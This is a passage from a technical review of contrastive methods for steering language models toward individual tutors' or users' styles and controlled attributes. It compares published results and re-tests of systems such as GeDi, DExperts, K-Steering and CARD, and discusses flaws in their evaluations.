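| Carl | 90% | 20% | 5% |
| Dan | 90% | 20% | 5% |
| Average | 90% | 50% | 15% |

Subtracting the average from Ann leaves 30 points of praise and 15 of emoji. The maths cancels because all four tutors teach it. *SYNC* (2026), a method for combining several personas, relies on the same cancellation when it averages the differences between paired responses. But subtracting the average from Beth leaves 30 points of praise and 5 of emoji, which is almost the same direction as Ann's. A model steered by either difference would sound like a warm tutor, and readers would struggle to tell whether it was Ann or Beth.

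Subtracting Beth's rates from Ann's leaves only a 10-point difference in emoji use. Adding this difference to an average tutor would give more emoji but none of Ann's praise. Because the difference is small, a trainer would also be tempted to scale it up. Scaling it to the size of the difference between Ann and the average would raise emoji use from 15% to nearly 50% of turns, compared with Ann's actual 30%. The 10-point gap may also be due to chance, since its standard error is about 14 points with 20 turns from each tutor.

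Close negatives also take more work than an average. One average can be used for every tutor or user, whereas 21 tutors form 210 pairs and 200 users form 19,900. The discriminative term picks out close negatives automatically, because it pushes hardest against the values that are easiest to confuse, but it needs a pass through the model for every value.

*Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) trains a model to write user profiles, with a reward based on whether a judge can match profiles to users. The other users are easy to sample at random, but most are then too simple to tell apart. When they write about unrelated topics, the reward saturates and provides little gradient. A stricter version, BUMP+, uses the most similar users in the training batch, which it finds with one extra pass of an embedding model per item.

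### One direction for 21 tutors

Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, contrasted each tutor with an average tutor. Their data came from online maths chats between students and 21 tutors. Each tutor had 74 training dialogues on average, but the numbers varied widely. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on all the tutors' replies with the plain loss. This model then generated a reply at each point in the dialogues to represent the average tutor.

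They next froze the model and trained one steering vector v for all the tutors, with a separate strength δᵢ for each tutor i.

The loss is the same as BiPO's, but without the random sign changes. It falls when steering with δᵢv makes the tutor's real reply more likely than it was without steering, and the model's own reply less likely. The contrast acts on likelihoods, and it compares each tutor with the average, not with other individual tutors. The strengths δᵢ must be positive and average 1, because otherwise doubling v and halving every strength would leave every δᵢv unchanged. During generation, another factor α scales the whole intervention.

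The results below use α = 1. Similarity is the cosine between sentence embeddings of the generated reply and the real one. A language model also judged which of two replies was closer to the tutor's real style, so 50% would mean no difference.

| Part of the dialogue | Similarity, unsteered | Similarity, steered | Judge preferred steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tenth | 0.392 | 0.321 | 57.1% |
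| Middle | 0.385 | 0.426 | 58.7% |
| Last tenth | 0.330 | 0.349 | 56.4% |

Steering helped most in the middle of conversations, where the tutors do most of their teaching, but it made opening turns less similar to the real ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that this happened because greetings are generic and the vector exaggerates the tutor's style in them.

At α = 1, the steered replies were also longer. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which sums log-probabilities over tokens without dividing by length. The same gain per token therefore has a larger effect on the loss in a long reply, and training favours continuing over stopping. In both training pairs they print, the real reply has several clauses and the model's reply is very short (one is just "Great!"). Making the end of a turn less likely would lower the loss on such pairs regardless of the tutor's style.

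They addressed this by scaling the steering vector down. At α = 0.5, overlap with the real wording was slightly better than without steering (ROUGE-L of 0.187 against 0.179), but the judge preferred the steered replies only 53.9% of the time, compared with 58.2% at full strength. Some of the preference at full strength may have been for longer replies. Dividing the log-likelihoods by length, as RePS does, would be a more direct fix.

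The shared direction is a more serious limitation. In the example above, Ann uses more praise than average and Carl uses less, so they need opposite adjustments, but a single vector with positive strengths moves both the same way. The vector can mainly capture what all the real replies share and the model's replies lack, which may be a human way of chatting more than any tutor's style.

The learned strengths support this reading, since they typically differ from the average by only about 10%. Lee and colleagues still see a pattern in them. The tutor with the lowest strength encourages students and explains each step, those in the middle are brisker, and the one with the highest mainly gets the task done. But this pattern is based on only a few dialogues, and oddly, the vector is applied more strongly for the brisker tutors even though it lengthens replies. In one example, the steered model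 imitated the highest-strength tutor by answering "Yes" to a student who had just made a mistake.

Lee and colleagues did not train the same vector only to raise the likelihood of the real replies, so their results don't isolate the effect of the contrast. They also did not swap strengths between tutors, which would show whether the tutor-specific strengths matter. Another test would score each real reply under all 21 strengths and count how often the right tutor's strength scored highest, where chance is about 5%. The model also sees the tutor's earlier turns in the dialogue, so the "average" reply may already imitate the tutor somewhat.

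### Random other users

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, used other people's writing as the negative examples. Their system, GLASS, computes steering vectors for 200 users of LLaMA-3-8B without any training loss, so the contrast acts directly on activations. Each user gets a global vector, which averages the sparse-autoencoder features of their past texts without comparing them to anyone else's. Each user also gets a local vector for each cluster of similar requests, computed by contrasting their writing with other people's.

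To compute a local vector, the model reads a text that the user wrote in response to a request, preceded by other samples of that user's writing. It then answers the same request after reading samples from random other users. The vector is the average difference between the activations in the two cases. Because the request is the same, subtracting cancels much of the content, but the difference between human and machine writing remains, since the user wrote one text and the model wrote the other.

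The table gives ROUGE-L scores against what the user wrote. StyleVector, an earlier method, contrasts the user's texts with unpersonalised text, which is close to using an average.

| Method | News headlines | Titles of research papers |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 0.388 |
| StyleVector | 0.152 | 0.394 |
| GLASS, local vectors only | 0.138 | 0.390 |
| GLASS, global vector only | 0.155 | 0.410 |
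| GLASS, both | 0.164 | 0.430 |

Most of the improvement came from the global vector, which uses no negatives. Adding the contrastive vectors to it helped, but on their own they were barely better than no personalisation and worse than StyleVector. This is weak evidence that an average negative works better than using random users as negatives, although the contrastive vectors might have done better alone if their settings had been tuned for that.

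When Chen and colleagues built the local vectors without negatives, the overlap on product reviews fell substantially. This shows that subtracting something helps, but not that random users are the right thing to subtract. The benefit is unsurprising, because raw activations contain much that is common to all text.

In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared negatives more directly. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on book reviews by selected Amazon users, then trained it further with DPO to prefer each user's real review to a negative. ROUGE-1, another measure of overlap, rose from 0.308 before DPO to 0.360 when the negatives were other users' reviews and to 0.332 when the model wrote them. But two other rules for choosing pairs did better with model-written negatives, so the best source of negatives seems to depend on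 how the rest of the method uses them.

On three other tasks, DPO with model-written negatives made the fine-tuned model much worse. ROUGE-1 fell from 0.367 to 0.249 on abstracts, from 0.441 to 0.327 on product reviews and from 0.224 to 0.164 on headlines. One possible reason is that the DPO loss depends only on the relative likelihood of the two texts, so it can fall while the user's own text becomes less likely.

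Choosing the most extreme negatives does not reliably improve results. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) samples several responses from a generic model and uses the one least likely to have come from the user as the negative. Jin and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method, which scored higher than random model-written negatives on both kinds of review but lower on abstracts and headlines. Their own method did better by choosing both sides of each pair from ten model responses, based on overlap with the user's real text, but the evaluation also measured overlap, so the method had the advantage of training on the test measure.

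### Similar users

Comparing a user with similar users requires a way to find those users. *Measuring What Makes You Unique* (2025) selects representative users for comparison and puts the differences into the prompt as text. In *CARD*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) group users by the similarity of their past writing and train a small set of added weights for each group with the plain loss. The group's model then answers a request that the user has already answered, and its answer becomes the negative example.

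In the earlier example, Ann and Beth would probably share a group. The group's weights would supply the praise, and the contrast would supply Ann's extra emoji. This avoids the main defect of a close negative, which is that it omits whatever the two people share.

Each user has a vector of 128 numbers that adjusts the probabilities of the next token. The loss makes the user's real text more likely than the group's answer. On news headlines with Qwen3-8B, ROUGE-1 was 0.146 without personalisation, 0.148 with the group weights alone, 0.207 with the user vectors alone and 0.218 with both. The user vectors therefore accounted for nearly all of the gain. However, the group weights alone scored much better than no personalisation in human ratings, so word overlap probably understates their effect.

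The score depended heavily on the size of the user vector. With 32 numbers per user it was 0.149, barely above the score without personalisation, and with 256 it fell back to 0.183. The systems differ too much to compare directly, but these results make one number per tutor look very small. Song and colleagues also found that applying the user vectors too strongly made quality drop sharply, as the small example would suggest. They did not try replacing only the group's answers with average or random negatives, so the benefit of the closer contrast is untested.

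### Wrong answers to the same question

Another option is to contrast a person's answer with the answers that person did not give. Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, did this in a system called QuirkyMind, which is meant for people with unexpected combinations of opinions, such as a climate activist who supports nuclear energy. The data are survey answers from the American Trends Panel, with 200 to 400 respondents and 12 questions for each of seven topics.

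The contrastive objective applies to representations. A small trained network maps the model's hidden state for a persona and a question into a space of sentence embeddings.

The loss has the same form as the discriminative term, but it scores each answer by its cosine similarity to the mapped state instead of its log-likelihood. It compares only the answer options for that question. Ordinary likelihood training then teaches the model to put the answer into words, and the two steps alternate.

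The negatives are easy to obtain and closely matched, because all the options answer the same question. But the loss separates a few answers rather than hundreds of respondents, so it distinguishes two respondents only where their answers differ and ignores differences in how they write.

This study has the clearest ablation of the contrastive step. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy averaged 40.7% over the seven topics. It fell to about 27% without the contrastive step and to 38.4% without the likelihood step.

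The largest drop was on politics, from 48.4% to 13.8%, but the higher score may not reflect better knowledge of individuals. Llama, Qwen and Mistral all scored exactly 13.8% when they had only a prompt. Three models would be unlikely to get the same score if they were telling respondents apart, so they probably gave everyone the same answer. If so, switching to a more popular answer would raise accuracy without any personalisation. With politics excluded, the contrastive step still added about 10 points.

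The ablation covers only multiple-choice answers. For written text, Chu and colleagues compared whole systems on 400 personas from PersonaChat, a collection of dialogues with short character descriptions. They measured how distinct each persona's text was (individuation) and how much it amplified stereotypes (exaggeration).

| Method | Individuation | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 0.931 | 0.725 |
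| Prefix with sentence embeddings | 0.947 | 0.801 |
| QuirkyMind | 0.989 | 0.862 |
| PSP, an earlier soft-prompt method | 0.989 | 0.873 |

The more distinct personas were also more exaggerated, which suggests that distinctness is a poor goal by itself. A caricature of Ann is easier to tell from Beth than an accurate portrayal of Ann is. Contrast is not the only cause of the exaggeration, since PSP had the most and does not use QuirkyMind's contrastive step.

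### One classifier for all the tones

In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier on all the labels, so they did not have to choose a negative. The classifier in their method, K-Steering, is a small neural network that takes a language model's activations as input and gives every label a score (a logit). One dataset has six tones, including casual, empathetic and expert, and the other has ten styles of debate. GeDi reduced many topics to a yes-or-no question to save computation, but K-Steering needs only one pass through the language model to score every label.

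The classifier steers the text during generation. It computes a loss from the current activations a,

L = −(mean logit of the wanted labels) + (mean logit of the unwanted labels)

and changes the activations to a − α∇L. The direction depends on the activations, unlike a fixed steering vector.

Training makes the labels compete, because the classifier's probabilities must sum to 1. Steering towards a label with no unwanted labels specified loses part of this competition. Writing z_y for the logit of label y, the gradient of its log-probability is

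∇ log p(y) = ∇z_y − Σ_y′ p(y′) · ∇z_y′

K-Steering follows only the first term of the gradient, so it can raise the score for "empathetic" partly through features that also indicate "helpful". The full gradient would subtract those features. Manually listing "helpful" as unwanted restores some of the contrast.

The main tests used only wanted labels. The baseline, contrastive activation addition, used prompts for any of the other labels as negatives, so it contrasted each label with something like an average of the others. The table gives the results for single labels. The first two score columns show how much steering raised the label's probability, as measured by a second classifier applied to the model's final layer. The last two show a language model's judgments of the text itself, for the label on which the classifier's scores differed most between the methods.

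| Dataset and model | Classifier, baseline | Classifier, K-Steering | Judge, baseline | Judge, K-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tones, OLMo-2-7B | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Tones, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Tones, Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Debate, OLMo-2-7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Debate, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

K-Steering won all five comparisons by classifier, but two of them showed almost no difference in the judge's evaluation. The second classifier had the same design as the one that did the steering, which probably helped K-Steering. When combinations of two and three labels are included, the judge and the classifier favored the same method in 10 of 15 cases, even though these 15 had the largest gaps.

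Oozeer and colleagues also steered towards one debate style and away from another at every layer of Llama-3.2-3B. Over six pairs of styles, K-Steering averaged 0.75 and the simpler vectors 0.78. When the goal was only to remove a label, K-Steering did better on six of the ten debate styles but on none of the six tones. They did not compare steering towards the same label with and without marking similar labels as unwanted, so the effect of the contrast was not isolated.

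## The systems re-tested under common conditions

The accuracy scores in the original papers came from different tests, so a system that scored 95% in one might have scored 80% in another. Krause and colleagues had GeDi continue passages from books and scored the results with a RoBERTa classifier. Zhang and Song tested DisCup on openings from general web text with a DistilBERT classifier. Yu and colleagues prompted their system with short phrases and used a BERT classifier trained on film reviews.

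Lorandi and Belz ran twelve systems on the same openings and scored the outputs with the same classifiers. Their literature search found 44 papers on controlling sentiment, topic or keywords, but only ten offered both code and trained models. They dropped two systems whose topics didn't match the others, then added two popular baselines and two prompted models from 2023, Llama 2 70B and Falcon 40B. The comparison excludes contrastive prefixes because they had no public code.

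Each system continued up to 7,231 openings for every attribute value, with three random seeds. About 69% of the openings were neutral ones from web text, so these dominate the averages. Lorandi and Belz aimed to run each system with its published settings, but their appendix lists different settings for DExperts and for GeDi's topic control. The systems also differ in base model, training data and method, so the comparison can't show the effect of the discriminative term alone. For GeDi, Lorandi and Belz don't report whether the guides were trained with that term, and Krause and colleagues had trained guides with and without it.

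### Sentiment

The table shows the share of texts that each classifier assigned to the requested sentiment. The paper on the PriorControl method also re-ran contrastive prefixes.

| System | DistilBERT | T5 | DeBERTa | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriorControl | 92.8% | 92.8% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| DisCup | 92.9% | 92.5% | 89.1% | 91.5% |
| GeDi | 95.0% | 97.6% | 81.0% | 91.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, instruction only | 90.6% | 92.3% | 89.3% | 90.7% |
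| Falcon 40B, instruction only | 79.8% | 79.7% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| PPLM | 74.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| BOLT | 65.0% | 62.6% | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| CAT-PAW | 61.2% | 60.8% | 61.2% | 61.1% |
| DExperts | 50.5% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 50.4% |

The top four averages are within two points of one another, and their order depends on which classifier scores the texts. GeDi ranks first when scored by DistilBERT or T5 but fourth when scored by DeBERTa. With a majority vote of the three classifiers on each text, GeDi rises to first place with 97.4%.

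Lorandi and Belz preferred the average to a vote, because DeBERTa agrees least with the other two classifiers and would often be outvoted. But outvoting it may be justified here. On Yelp reviews with known labels, DeBERTa recognised only 73% of the positive ones, compared with 97% for T5, though it made very few mistakes on the negative ones. A system that always wrote correct, Yelp-like text would therefore score about 86% by this classifier. GeDi scored 81.0%, not far below that, and did worse on positive requests, as expected if DeBERTa was missing positive text.

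PriorControl and DisCup both exceeded 86%, so the classifier can recognise some kinds of positive text. Gu and colleagues, who developed PriorControl, also supplied the DeBERTa classifier. This may have helped their system, but Lorandi and Belz did not test this possibility.

Llama 2 came close to the specialised systems without any training for the task, but it needed about 138 GB of memory, compared with 9 GB for GeDi and 5 GB for DisCup. Adding two examples to its instruction lowered its accuracy from 90.7% to 82.1%, probably because the examples were poor. The "negative" example for web text was a neutral sentence about the size of a test model for a sail, and the "positive" one was about the cooling of the moon's interior.

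### Two systems at chance

The DExperts result almost certainly comes from a mistake in the settings. Liu and colleagues used a steering strength of 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text, but the appendix to the re-test lists it as 0.0. A strength of 0.0 removes the experts' influence and leaves plain GPT-2, which would score about 50%. The result is therefore not evidence that GeDi controls sentiment better than DExperts.

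Something similar may have happened in the test of combined attributes. Multi CTG, the method Gu and colleagues introduced in *A Distributional Lens*, got the sentiment right in 50.1% of texts, the topic in 24.9% and both in 12.5%. These are almost exactly the chance rates for two sentiments and four topics. The cause isn't clear from the listed settings, but a working system would be unlikely to match chance so closely on all three measures.

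Among the systems whose control worked, scores were considerably lower when a text had to have both attributes. PriorControl averaged 75.2% per attribute but got both right in only 53.9% of texts. Llama 2, given only an instruction, averaged 71.6% and got both right in 48.4%.

### Topic

GeDi and PriorControl were far ahead on the four news topics:

| System | DistilBERT | BERT | DeBERTa | Average |
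|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriorControl | 87.0% | 85.6% | 80.2% | 84.3% |
| GeDi | 85.8% | 85.4% | 80.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, instruction only | 59.2% | 59.9% | 47.6% | 55.6% |
| Falcon 40B, instruction only | 50.3% | 48.5% | 38.8% | 45.9% |
| CTRL | 42.2% | 38.9% | 40.6% | 40.6% |

GeDi got this result with a steering strength of 30, a fifth of the setting that Krause and colleagues published for topics. CTRL, which uses plain conditional training, did much worse, but its control codes predate the test and match the test's topics poorly. The "Fitness" code had to stand in for sports, and no code covered world news.

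PPLM averaged 72.1% and CAT-PAW 62.0%, but they don't belong in the table because they supported only science-related topics. Science and technology was the easiest topic for every system, and plain GPT-2 already tends to write about it.

Some of the gap between GeDi and Llama 2 probably arises because GeDi and all three classifiers learned their topics from AG News. Llama 2 received only an instruction to write a text "with a World topic", which didn't explain that "World" means international news in AG News.

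A second test gave less reason to doubt the classifiers. *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (2026) compared small trained add-ons for a language model, some trained on AG News topics and others on DBPedia topics. The AG News add-ons usually scored best with classifiers also trained on AG News. An instruction-tuned model used as a judge gave closely matching results, with correlations of about 0.9 or higher, which suggests that the classifiers were not simply favouring their own training data. This agreement doesn't show how much a clearer instruction would have helped Llama 2.

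### Fluency

GeDi and DisCup paid for their control with low fluency scores. By SLOR on sentiment, GeDi ranked seventh of the nine systems and DisCup eighth. SLOR compares the probability of a text under a language model, p(x), with the product of its tokens' probabilities out of context, p_u(x):

SLOR(x) = (1/n) · [ log p(x) − log p_u(x) ]

Suppose a plain sentence has an average log-probability of −3 per token in context and −8 out of context, while a technical one averages −5 and −11. The plain sentence has a much better perplexity, at 20 against 148, but the technical one has a slightly better SLOR, at 6 against 5, because SLOR adjusts for how rare its words are.

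| System | Perplexity | SLOR | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOLT | 17.0 | 13.2 | 72.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, instruction only | 46.8 | 12.9 | 61.1% |
| PPLM | 29.9 | 12.9 | 62.3% |
| PriorControl | 74.6 | 12.0 | 69.1% |
| GeDi | 98.9 | 11.5 | 88.1% |
| DisCup | 117.5 | 11.4 | 82.5% |

SLOR corrects for rare words but not for repetition. When a text repeats an unusual phrase, the later copies are easy to predict in context, while the words remain rare out of context, so the score goes up. In the topic test, CTRL had the highest SLOR, at 15.0, but only 8.5% of its three-word sequences were distinct, compared with at least 59% for every other system. CTRL's texts could be longer, which lowers that share, but length alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

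GeDi and DisCup had much more varied wording than the systems above them in the table, which may partly explain their low SLOR. Human raters could distinguish varied text from incoherent text, but Lorandi and Belz used only automatic measures. In experiments by Qian and colleagues, crowd workers did rate GeDi's writing poorly.

### Changes from the published scores

For eight results, the re-test shared a set of openings with the original paper. GeDi is not among them.

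| System and attribute | Original | Re-test | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% | −44.9 |
| BOLT, sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% | −15.2 |
| PriorControl, sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% | −8.1 |
| PriorControl, topic | 97.8% | 89.7% | −8.1 |
| DisCup, sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% | −2.1 |
| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% | +3.4 |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% | +13.2 |
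| CAT-PAW, topic | 49.1% | 76.5% | +27.4 |

Lorandi and Belz conclude that published claims may substantially misrepresent what systems can do, since five of the eight scores fell and the old and new scores correlated at only 0.31. Much of the discrepancy comes from DExperts. Without it, four scores fell and three rose, the average change was a gain of 1.5 points, and the correlation was about 0.74. The remaining scores still moved by up to 27 points, which is more than most of the improvements reported for contrastive training, but they don't show that published scores are generally exaggerated. DisCup, the only system here with both a contrastive training loss and a valid re-test on its original openings, lost just two points.

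### Control over longer texts

The re-tested systems also generated texts of different lengths. DisCup and DExperts stopped after 20 tokens, PriorControl after 50 and GeDi after 100. This probably favoured DisCup, because control tends to weaken as a text gets longer.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LaPA²*, attribute this weakening to "attention dilution". A transformer reads earlier tokens through attention weights that sum to 1. If every position gets the same weight on average, a prefix of length l_pre in a sequence of total length l receives

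prefix share = l_pre / l

If attention were spread evenly, a prefix of 20 positions followed by an opening of 5 tokens would receive 22% of it after 64 generated tokens and 4% after 512. Real attention is uneven, but the prefix's share still falls in proportion to 1/l as long as prefix positions don't draw ever more attention relative to the other positions. Yang and colleagues measured attention in GPT-2 and found that the prefix's share closely followed such a curve.

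Their repair adds α · log(l / l_pre) to the attention score of each prefix position before the weights are normalised. With α = ½, the shares in the example become 38% and 17%. With α = 1, the share would level off at one half. The repair requires no training or extra passes through the model.

Three methods were tested on GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. The first uses a prefix directly. The second, labelled "Con-Prefix", amplifies the difference that the prefix makes to the next-token probabilities. The third, Air-Decoding, reweights those probabilities with Bayes' rule, much as GeDi does.

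| Method and attribute | 64 tokens | 512 tokens | 512 tokens, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prefix, sentiment | 67.5% | 64.6% | 73.3% |
| Con-Prefix, sentiment | 83.7% | 79.1% | 82.7% |
| Air-Decoding, sentiment | 96.1% | 89.1% | 94.3% |
| Direct prefix, topic | 70.8% | 70.3% | 72.2% |
| Con-Prefix, topic | 88.7% | 69.2% | 73.9% |
| Air-Decoding, topic | 96.2% | 81.2% | 84.1% |

Con-Prefix led the direct prefix by 18 points on topic at 64 tokens, but this lead had disappeared by 512. Yang and colleagues credit Con-Prefix to Qian and colleagues, but it is probably not the system they trained. Its sentiment prefixes were the written phrases "Very positive:" and "Very negative:", which involve no training, and its topic prefixes came from the developers of Air-Decoding. The result is therefore better evidence about contrast during generation than about the discriminative term, though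 it would be a serious problem for contrastive prefixes if they lost their lead in the same way.

Control does seem to fail in later text. In Air-Decoding's 512-token texts, 92.5% of first halves had the right sentiment, compared with 74.9% of second halves. Attention dilution may explain only part of the failure. The direct prefix depends on attention just as much, yet its topic accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because its long texts were repetitive and so stayed on one subject. FreeCtrl, which uses no prefix, also fell from 74.4% to 63.0% on topic. The repair recovered only about 5 of the 20 points that Con-Prefix lost on topic, though it did much better on sentiment.

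The repair raised perplexity on sentiment by about half at 512 tokens, from 21.7 to 33.7 for Air-Decoding. Three raters scored the direct prefix on sentiment and Air-Decoding on topic. They found fluency about the same with and without the repair, which improved relevance by 0.22 and 0.24 points respectively on a five-point scale.

Larger models mostly didn't show the problem. With a written instruction to be non-toxic, Llama 2 13B had an average toxicity score of 38.2 at 64 tokens and 36.5 at 512. Among the prefix methods tried on three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, only one clearly got worse with length, and only on one model.

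### Newer prompted models

Tests from 2026 have mostly moved from positive and negative sentiment to finer distinctions. *GenCtrl* (2026) asked small models for text at a given level of formality between 0 and 1, with up to five turns of dialogue to reach it. Without examples, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B all tended to write formal text, and none could produce the full range. Five examples helped Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Among Qwen models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models did better, but most of the improvement came by 4 billion parameters.

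Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2026), in *SENSESHIFT*, asked models to replace one sentence in a story or review with a sentence at a given sentiment score from −1 to 1. The prompted models included Qwen 3 32B, GPT-4o-mini and the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss. A trained model with at most 395 million parameters followed the scores more closely than any of them. It learned by filling in masked words after a sentiment marker, which is conditional training with no discriminative term. But the marker values came from VADER, an automatic sentiment scorer that also graded the results. The prompted models were at a disadvantage because they had never seen VADER's scale.

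Prompting did better than RePS steering vectors in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers sentiment, personality and features of language such as redundancy. It scores answers the same way as AxBench, but on a scale from 0 to 4. On Gemma-2-9B, a written instruction averaged 3.10 and RePS averaged 2.56. The two were almost equal for a broad request such as enthusiasm, at 3.18 and 3.21 respectively. When the text had to include a specific word such as "hooray", the instruction scored 2.99 and RePS scored 1.64.

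Examples helped here, unlike in the tests of Llama 2. Xu and colleagues put three pairs of answers in the prompt, each with one answer that had the requested property and one that lacked it. This raised the average from 2.90 to 3.35 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.90 to 3.24 on Qwen-2.5-7B, but made almost no difference on Gemma. They didn't try using only the answers that had the property, so the gain could come from having examples at all rather than from the contrast.
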